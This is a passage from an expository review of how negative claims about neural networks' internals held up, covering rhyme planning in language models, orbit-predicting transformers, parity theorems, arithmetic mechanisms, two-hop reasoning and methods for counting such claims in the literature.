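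One objection was that these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompt at the line break, injected a word there, and let the models write the whole line, 8,640 times in total. In one set of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, the injection was strong enough to make the injected word the first word of the new line 703 times. Yet there was no sign that the injection redirected the rhyme at the end. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and still rhymes with the original poem.

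These tests depended on finding the right features. Anthropic had traced its features backwards from the word that Claude eventually wrote. Jacopin had no tool for doing that with open transcoders, so he picked features by which words they promote, a method that favors features that promote a word for immediate output. His last experiment used patching, which didn't require picking features. He gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems whose text up to the line break differed only in the last word, and copied the activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so the model encodes something about the last word there but appears not to use it for the rhyme.

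An earlier version of the paper concluded that these models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin withdrew that claim and described his result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than anything he tested. He also found a bug in his earlier work, which had reported rhyme features active at the end of the prompt. The software was reading from the wrong place in the network, and the correct activation was exactly zero.

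### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, backward planning, requires that the model's representation of the coming word also shape the words before it. Finding where a model stores the rhyme does not show this, because the model might use the rhyme only to choose the last word, as a poet might glance back at the previous line just before finishing the current one.

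In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found little of this planning in the Qwen-3 models. They had each model write a second line for 985 first lines, and traced circuits for some of the successful rhymes. The larger models usually begin the second line with hardly any sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyming sound from there. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by the researchers' definition.

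They then removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model finish each one, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to suit that rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce the rhyme after the altered line than after the original. It was about equally likely to do so after both. The exceptions were short stock phrases. In a few couplets a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and adding such features to ordinary prose sometimes made a model write the whole phrase.

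Maar and colleagues tested the same idea differently and got a different answer. They deleted the first line, removed the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill it in. With no rhyme left to match, all 23 models still chose a word from the intended rhyme group more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to it about as well. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" clearly leads to "light".

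The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view and kept steering, so the model could get the rhyme directly, and any extra effect of the lead-up would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed that direct source, which makes their test better at detecting a weak effect. But their test may also detect things other than planning. A first line that ends in "bright" is often about light or darkness, so the second line will be too, and a line on that subject tends to end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model chose the rhyme in advance. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often rhymes from the other groups turned up, which does not rule this out.

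*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's carrot couplet. The model replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote a word that the model would write later. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and remove the later word from the text. No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the point where the model wrote "habit", so it seems to have improvised. The test covered only one poem, and the search would have missed a plan spread over features that don't directly promote the word.

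### Planning outside poetry

The same small model does plan on some coding tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 simple programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solves. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing a "1" near the end of the command. Features for that "1" were active when the model wrote a comma several steps earlier. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

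Even a precise definition was hard to apply to the other 36 tasks. In some, the later word already appeared in the prompt, so a feature for it might have reflected what the model had read rather than what it was going to write. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which shows that the intervention broke something but not that it removed a plan.

The clearest cases of planning in ordinary language involve grammar over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice of article in phrases such as "an accountant", and also sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where a model needs the answer, 1, before it can choose "is" over "are". Models below 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", even though some of them had features for the coming number. Maar and colleagues steered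 23 models at the question mark of a simple question, for example from the answer "eye" towards "heart", and all of them then used "an" less and "a" more. That fits with planning one word ahead, which is much less than planning a line of verse around its ending.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed blocks of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between the codes for different blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In tasks that required looking further ahead, activations from before the model's first output carried information about words well beyond the next one, but where local grammar was enough, the information was mostly about the next word. The models also kept information about correct answers they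 did not give, as one might expect if they had considered alternatives. But mutual information is not evidence that a model uses the information, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat their measure as a way to compare settings, not as a score for planning.

### Why one model gets several verdicts

These papers seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, while Nainani and colleagues say it isn't universal. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each group counted as planning.

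| Study | What counts as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Computing something of no use for the next word because it helps later | Little in GPT-2-size models, more in larger ones |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for a later word change the next word, a word in between and the later word itself | Absent in one couplet, present in 13 of 24 classified code tasks |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Activations carry information about later words and about alternatives | Depends on the task |
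| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the lead-up favors it | Present in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes both that word and a fitting lead-up | Present for some grammar, mostly absent for couplets |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the line-break activations changes the rhyme | Present in 1 of 14 models |
| Jacopin | Features for the rhyme are active at the line break and control the line's ending | Not recovered in 4 small models |

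Qwen3-32B is the simplest example. Maar and colleagues conclude that it plans, while Ma and Rui conclude that it has no active planning site at the line break. Both groups found that changing the last word's activations alters the rhyme and changing the line break's does not, so they disagree only about whether to call this planning. Maar and colleagues accept that a plan can be located at the last word. Ma and Rui take influence from that position to mean only that the model keeps using the word it has to rhyme with.

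Maar and colleagues found planning in a set of models that includes Gemma 2 2B. In other studies, Gemma 2 2B improvised on the carrot couplet but planned for some of its code, and in Jacopin's experiments its line break had no detectable influence on the rhyme. All four results can be true because the studies measured different things. A model might copy the rhyming sound just before it writes the rhyme, favor a few words that suit the rhyme earlier in the line, and prepare further ahead only in code, where a wrong early choice ruins the program.

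Some tasks look like planning but don't fit the definitions well. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies requests for a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The model gets the length almost exactly right up to ten words, and at 24 words its median error is below four. The task seems to require looking ahead, but because the final word is in the prompt, the case would be ambiguous under Nainani and colleagues' rules however well the model performed.

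Researchers still disagree about whether small models shape a line to suit its rhyme. A test that could help settle this would remove the first line, as Maar and colleagues did, but compare lines on the same subject with different rhymes.

### What the case counts as

The scope of the claim determines how a tally of negative claims should record this case. The middle claim in the table below is that the mechanism is present, a generalization people might draw from the Claude result, so its verdict applies to the corresponding denial.

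| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| "No language model plans" | Overturned |
| "Small open models plan their rhymes at the line break" | The denial is confirmed for most of the small models searched, with one likely exception, and untested for the rest |
| "This model does not plan" | Depends on the model, and often on the task |

The universal claim is false on almost any definition. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a sufficient counterexample, and the larger Qwen-3 models are independent ones, because their features for "accountant" meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The claim would therefore still be false if Anthropic's result turned out to be an artifact of its transcoder. Wu and colleagues' narrower claim, that models the size of GPT-2 do little planning, still stands. None of the rhyme studies tested it, and the results on larger models don't count against it, since Wu and colleagues limited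 it to small models and themselves found more pre-caching in larger ones.

The Claude result did not carry over to most of the small open models tested. The best evidence about the line break comes from patching. Eleven of Ma and Rui's models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none of them showed a clear effect. Neither did Gemma 2 2B in Jacopin's patching. Gemma 2 9B is the likely exception, if nine billion parameters counts as small. The smallest models are weak evidence because they rhyme so badly.

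A claim that a particular model does not plan needs to specify what the model isn't planning. The general claim has been overturned for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although nobody found a plan for about half of its poems. It has also been overturned for Gemma 2 2B by evidence of planning in its code, but the one search that could have found a rhyme plan for its carrot couplet did not find one. Two kinds of intervention confirm that Qwen3-32B does not use a rhyme plan at the line break.

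These choices greatly affect any count. A list of famous stories would include this case once, as a negative claim that failed. But if someone had made a separate claim about each of Ma and Rui's 14 models that it did not use a rhyme plan at the line break, 13 of those claims would have been correct, judging by the patching results.

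## Which negative claims were tested and held up?

Some narrow negative claims held up in the rhyme experiments, such as the claim that Qwen3-32B does not use a rhyme plan at the line break. Other negative claims have also held up under serious testing, and one of the most closely examined is about a network that predicts the motion of planets.

### Good orbits, bad forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the planets' positions as sequences, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the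 next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions capture, so 1 is perfect). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

A network could do this well by using Newton's law or by continuing familiar curves. To tell the difference, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network handles a new task. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to favor some ways of generalizing over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favor rules based on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state* of the system. Their test is called an inductive bias probe, but it retrains the network instead of reading its activations:

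1. Pick a random rule that turns a state into a number, such as a weighted sum of its entries, and use it to label 100 points on simulated orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) on those 100 labels.
3. Have the copy predict labels for a fixed set of other points.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of points, and check whether points with similar states get similar predictions.

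For two points $x_i$ and $x_j$, let $\hat m_D$ be the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The comparison in the last step is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right].$$

A value near zero means that the copies treat the two points alike, whatever rule they learned. Vafa and colleagues computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The network's values did not match the oracle's, as they would have if the network generalized from the state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

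The researchers first fine-tuned the network on the gravitational force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance.

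An oracle with the same labels led to the correct law in all five samples, so the labels were sufficient and the formula search worked. But the oracle was given the state directly, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning would reveal Newton's law in a transformer that had learned it. The most useful control would test that.

The result held when the training data changed. A new transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, and its predictions implied $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits from five solar systems, with 10 of the 450 force values for each, and asked for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This small behavioral test of models from 2025 is much weaker evidence than the work on the orbit network.

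The same study also tested a transformer on Othello. Its top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning on arbitrary functions of the board, it often failed to tell different boards apart. It did worse on boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46 on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), than on boards with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. This result is compatible with the board representation found in Othello-GPT, because a network can encode the board and use it to pick legal moves without relying on it in a new task. The earlier training did help with another new task, raising the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more discs from 75% to 96%.

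Keyon Vafa kept the claim narrow in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). The team asked only whether such systems had gotten from predictions to a world model "so far", not whether they could or would.

### Two re-examinations of the orbit result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) started with the network that Vafa's team had released. The network sorts each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and represents each bin with a vector. These vectors are random when training starts, so neighboring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. On this internal map, a circular orbit appears as four blurry clusters.

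Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances cannot compute gravity. This is plausible but incomplete, because they probed only the network's input vectors. The network predicts positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must recover much finer detail than the input map shows.

They then trained new transformers on simpler data, a single planet orbiting a fixed star, and made three changes. First, they gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins. This made errors build up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. They therefore made a second change, adding noise to the past positions during training to make the network more robust. Third, they shortened the context, the stretch of past positions the network can see, from 100 positions to two.

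Some physics explains why the context matters. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_i}{\lVert \vec r_i \rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something equivalent to that pull. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes found this pattern:

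| Context | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts also made better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict orbits does little to favor Newton's method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from linear probes. The probes show that the short-context networks encode the force, but Liu and colleagues did not intervene to check that the networks use it.

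In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) challenged the original test. They replicated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, left its parameters unchanged, and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force and an average error of about 25%. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached a correlation of 0.45. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, as Vafa's team had done, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the activations. They concluded that the network had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed this encoding.

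If so, fine-tuning is an insensitive test. It can also produce false positives. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, probes on the unchanged networks found almost nothing, with an error of about 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned the answer during the test. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, a 2026 study of video generators, similarly cautions against judging internals by output, concluding that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law".

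The evidence that the orbit network encodes Newton's law is still modest. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, and Internò and colleagues list no comparison with an untrained network for this task. Their formula search found a $1/r^2$ term, but the formula also had a leftover sine term, and it was the best of seven candidates. They blame the failure of fine-tuning on narrow data in which every star has the same mass. That describes the test on our own solar system, but in Vafa's larger force test the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the sun, and the formulas were still nonsense.

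An intervention would be more informative. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes one on a transformer trained on a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator (such as a weight on a spring). Researchers edited the network's internal representation of the matrix exponential, which is used to calculate the system's later state from its current one, and the predictions shifted as the formula implies they should. Neither re-examination of the orbit result includes a test like this for force.

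The status of the orbit claim therefore depends on its wording:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The original network does not generalize by Newton's law when fine-tuned on a few examples | confirmed |
| The original network does not encode the force | doubtful, since a probe can read it approximately in a replication |
| Generic transformers trained on orbits do not learn an accurate representation of force | superseded by networks with continuous inputs and a short context |

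The confirmed claim is the one Vafa and colleagues tested most directly, and Internò's own fine-tuned network supports it. The claim about generic transformers is Liu and colleagues' summary of the earlier paper, and it is superseded if it describes the usual way of training these transformers. The new networks would have overturned a claim that no transformer could learn to represent the force, but Vafa and colleagues explicitly did not make that claim.

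### What theorems rule out

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* analyzed networks that compare a weighted sum of simple features of the input with a threshold. It proved that such a network can compute parity, meaning whether a string of $n$ zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, only if at least one of its features depends on all $n$ inputs. With two inputs, parity is the exclusive-or function, "one or the other but not both".

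To prove this, suppose that no feature depends on more than $d$ inputs, and that the weighted sum is positive for odd strings and negative for even ones. Reordering a string doesn't change its parity, so the weighted sum has the same sign for every ordering, and so does its average over all orderings. That average depends only on $k$, the number of ones, and is a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $d$. It changes sign between $k=0$ and $k=1$, between $k=1$ and $k=2$, and so on up to $k=n$. A polynomial with $n$ sign changes has at least $n$ roots, so its degree is at least $n$, and therefore $d \ge n$.

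Many people wrongly took this as a verdict on neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert encouraged them by guessing that adding layers would be a "sterile" extension, but they presented this as a judgment, not a proven result. Adding one hidden layer between input and output is enough to get around the theorem's limit. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes such a network, which Rumelhart and colleagues built in 1986 to compute parity for strings of any fixed length. Its hidden units check whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts their answers. Five ones give $1-1+1-1+1=1$, and four give 0. Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that a network with random starting parameters can learn parity.

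*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) also addresses parity, this time in transformers, and proves separate results for two kinds of attention. With hard attention, each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input symbols can make the heads attend to those symbols, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the input is. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, so a transformer with hard attention must fail to compute it on long strings. It must also fail at checking whether brackets are correctly nested.

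Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which gives some weight to every position. For these, Hahn proved that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the final activation by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The network's confidence about parity therefore approaches chance level on long strings. Hahn did not rule out that a network could still always be right, with very low confidence, and noted that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

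The paper's results are narrower than its abstract may suggest. In the abstract, Hahn writes that self-attention can handle neither repeating patterns such as parity nor nested structure unless the number of layers or heads grows with input length. But the discussion explains that for any maximum length, someone can build a transformer that handles every input up to that length perfectly, so Hahn did not consider the results conclusive evidence of practical limits on real systems. The theorems also don't cover a transformer that can write an unlimited number of intermediate steps before answering.

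Chiang and Cholak showed that the distinction between confidence and accuracy is real by building a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity in strings of any length. It has two layers. Let $n$ be the number of positions, including a marker at the start, and $k$ the number of ones. The first layer averages over all positions to get $k/n$, and each position then checks whether its own number equals $k$. In the second layer, one attention head favors odd positions and another favors even ones. Comparing their outputs reveals whether position $k$, and therefore $k$ itself, is odd. When $n$ is even, the final score is

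$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is any positive constant. The network converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and answers "odd" if this is above one half. With $n=100$ and $c=1$, the probability is about 0.50004 for odd strings and 0.49996 for even ones. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the network was always right, and its confidence faded just as Hahn had predicted. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction with three layers.

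Chiang and Cholak also removed the low confidence by using layer normalization, a rescaling step in standard transformers. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change in the input to any step causes only a proportionally small change in its output. Layer normalization in its original form violates this assumption because it can turn a tiny difference into a large one. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the formula to avoid numerical problems, and with that constant the theorem applies.

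However, they tried many settings and could not train a transformer to learn parity, even with the same number of layers and heads as the one they had built by hand. Slight changes to the parameter that computes $k/n$ made the error rise and fall so rapidly that gradual training would be unlikely to find the right value. The hand-built transformer disproves the claim that no transformer with soft attention can compute parity, but it provides little evidence about what training produces. The claim that standard transformers do not learn parity held up in their experiments.

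The theorem also led to the discovery of a practical problem. Transformers trained on strings of ten symbols to recognize whether the first symbol was a 1 did barely better than chance on strings of 1,000, because their attention to the first position became too diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the string, fixed this. A claim based on the first result that transformers can't carry this rule over to longer strings would have been correct for the standard design, but would no longer have held after a one-line change.

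### Arithmetic and the problem of a second mechanism

Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several language models solve problems such as "47 + 35 =" with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure for addition. They based this negative claim on what they found the models doing instead. They traced the answers to a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number falling in a certain range, and promote answers that fit it. No single pattern determines the sum, but together they can single out the right answer. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem reduced accuracy more than switching off other neurons.

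This is better evidence than a failed search for an algorithm, since it gives a positive account of how the models get their answers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark offered a rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which covered some of the same models. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly as a helix, using $a$ itself together with

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

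Each value of $T$ works like a clock face with $T$ hours. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and on the ten-hour clock the result gives the last digit of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this with interventions but did not fully explain how the neurons combine the angles.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that becomes active whenever the answer ends in 2 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but its activity repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the model represented numbers as positions on a ten-hour clock. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar mixture, with one path estimating the rough size of a sum and another computing its last digit. None of these accounts describes models carrying digits from column to column, so the narrow claim that they do not use the school method is well supported. Researchers dispute whether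 the models lack any systematic method, partly because they have not agreed on how orderly a set of heuristics must be to count as an algorithm.

The other weakness of this kind of confirmation is that finding one mechanism rules out another only if the first fully explains the model's behavior, and researchers rarely show that. In Othello-GPT, interventions on the board representation change the model's moves in the expected way. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found a bag of heuristics in an Othello model too. Taken alone, that analysis might have seemed to confirm that such models have no representation of the board.

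### Two-step reasoning without written steps

Researchers sometimes narrow their own negative claims. The question "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" takes two steps, from the book to Bram Stoker and from Stoker to Ireland. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can name Stoker first. Otherwise, it has to make the connection internally or have memorized the answer.

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. To rule out memorized answers, they fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. The models could answer when they were allowed to write out the steps. They could also answer without written steps if the two facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt. When the models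 had learned the facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance without written steps. This result, along with weak results on many types of real-world question, led the researchers to suggest that language models lack a general ability to reason in several steps internally.

A later version, more modestly titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, added the important result that models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew from their original training. They could not have memorized the answer, because the combined question was new. The paper now said that language models can do two-step reasoning without writing out the steps, and warned that artificial experiments can produce misleading failures as well as misleading successes. A fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may not be stored in the same form as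 one the model has met thousands of times.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, at least for this question.

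The broad claim that language models lack this ability has been overturned, partly by the revised paper itself. The revised paper still reports the narrower finding that the fine-tuned models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents. Counting the paper as a single failed prediction would leave out this finding, which held up.

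## How could all such claims be listed, and how many were never tested?

We know about the cases described so far because somebody tested the claim and wrote about the result, so they can't show how often negative claims fail. A fair estimate requires collecting claims from a source that was complete before anyone knew which claims would fail, such as every paper from certain conferences in certain years.

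There seems to be no systematic count of how negative claims about neural networks turned out. But several teams have built large lists of papers for other purposes, and one of these would be a reasonable place to start.

### The nearest existing list

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on the limitations of large language models. They collected about 246,000 papers from major conferences and a preprint server, dated between January 2022 and March 2025. A filter for 90 keywords related to language models left 64,110. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 on how much it discusses such limitations. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher make up the final list.

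The list suits the purpose because it includes papers based on what their abstracts say, regardless of what happened afterwards. It also ends in March 2025, so by December 2026 researchers had had at least 20 months to test each claim.

To check the ratings, four people labeled 445 of the papers by hand, though one of them labeled 195 alone. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

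$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 100 abstracts, each puts 30 in the "limitations" pile, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 58\%$, so kappa is $0.22/0.42$, or about 0.52.

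This version treats a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 0 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of papers to which one person gave $i$ and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. After several rounds of discussion, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.57 and a weighted kappa of 0.75, up from 0.27 and 0.62 at first. Llama's weighted agreement with the human ratings was 0.74, so it did about as well as another person would have.

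The weighted figure is higher because most disagreements were small. That level of agreement is good enough for studying trends, but the list includes only papers rated 3 or higher, and both the people and the model often confused 2s with 3s. Half of the listed papers are rated exactly 3. Another 24,721 papers are rated 2, which means they mention a limitation briefly, for example to justify a new method. These papers probably contain many offhand negative claims.

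The survey has no information about outcomes. Kostikova and colleagues measured how much attention each limitation received, and they caution that this does not show how severe the limitation is. They also had no reason to separate claims about a network's internals from claims about its behavior. One of their examples, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023), found that methods for measuring a model's beliefs fail to generalize. Another reports that the best model understood figurative language 22% of the time, compared with 97% for people. A third reports that language models are expensive to train, which isn't a negative claim. Most papers about bias or security don't make negative claims either, since they describe something that models do.

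Claims about missing capacities are most likely to appear in the papers on reasoning. Kostikova and colleagues grouped the papers by topic in two ways, and both put about 2,200 in that group. Nobody knows how many of these make a claim about a network's internals. If one in twenty of all the listed papers did, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 such papers. If every claim had a verdict, that would be enough to estimate an overturn rate near one half to within about 14 percentage points.

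Such a sample would still miss many claims. The keyword filter would probably exclude work on chess networks and planetary orbits, and the survey does not cover books, talks or anything before 2022. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) show how to measure such gaps in *Frontier Lag*. They searched for papers that test language models in applied fields such as medicine and law, and found 18,574. They then drew a random sample of papers on related topics that their search had missed, and used it to estimate that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers on those topics since 2023. Their list could also supply claims, though mostly about behavior.

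*What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) offers a third possibility. It covers 16,067 sections in which researchers describe the limitations of their own work. Most of these concern the study rather than the network, so they would yield fewer negative claims. The paper's method is more useful here than its data because it includes a procedure for handling unforeseen categories.

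### Rules for counting

Anyone who samples papers has to decide what counts as one claim. A workable unit is one missing capacity in one set of systems, as the claimant describes it. Counting each of the 14 models that Ma and Rui patched as a separate claim would give their paper 13 correct claims, which could outweigh everything else in a small sample. It is better to count one claim and record the number of models as part of its scope. A paper can still make several claims, as Hahn did by proving separate results for hard and soft attention. Claims from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so the analysis should not treat them as independent.

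Repeats need a rule too, or a famous claim would count once for every paper that cites it. A repeat that adds neither evidence nor scope should count as part of the original claim and take its date, while one that widens the claim should count as new. Some cases will be borderline. Thaeprasit and colleagues handled similar ones by having a language model group the new categories it had found and suggest what to do with each group. People then decided whether to add the group, merge it into an existing category, widen a definition or drop it. Agreement among their human coders was 0.644 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, so even trained people applying a written codebook differ fairly often.

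Coders should record a claim's scope before they see later evidence. A coder who knows of evidence that Claude plans its rhymes may interpret "language models don't plan" more broadly than one who doesn't. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, shows how rewording can widen a claim's scope. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" describes one observation, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about a changing population. Iacono concludes that researchers should update individual claims, not whole papers, because a single paper may contain both kinds of claim. Where the wording allows two readings, coders should record both.

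The basis for a claim is easier to record, though some claims have more than one. For a failed search, the coders should also note the method and whether that method had ever found the same mechanism in another network. Without these details, nobody can later tell a confirmed claim from an untested one.

At least two people who made neither the claim nor the discovery that supposedly refutes it should judge the claim separately, and a third person should settle disagreements. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a test set of papers independently, but then one of them directed a language model to settle their disagreements, which made that step less independent than it could have been.

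Judges also need a standard for the evidence used to refute a claim that a mechanism is absent, because a claim that one is present can be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades for claims about circuits, and a checklist that a language model applies to the written explanation. The checklist would catch a paper that omits an important check, but not one that reports a check that was done badly.

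Some verdicts will change, even when the judges are careful. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property called systematicity. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that they had trained a "perfectly systematic" network. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested that network under nearly the same conditions and found strings that it interpreted correctly but got wrong after a minor change. Slightly different training data could also produce a plainly unsystematic network. A coder might have recorded the 1988 claim as overturned in 2024, but should now mark it as disputed. Every verdict therefore needs a date, and the final count should show how much it depends on disputed cases.

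### Why claims go untested

Some claims are too vague to test. According to *Against LLM Reductionism*, people who call language models "just" autocomplete engines often imply more than they state, for instance that the models memorize and cannot generalize. If an experiment shows that a model does generalize, the speaker can fall back on the literal statement that it predicts the next word, which was never in dispute.

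Other claims are clear enough, but researchers have not agreed on what would count as evidence of the capacity. Those who looked for planning used at least seven criteria and reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Someone who makes such a claim without choosing a criterion can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the test measured something else.

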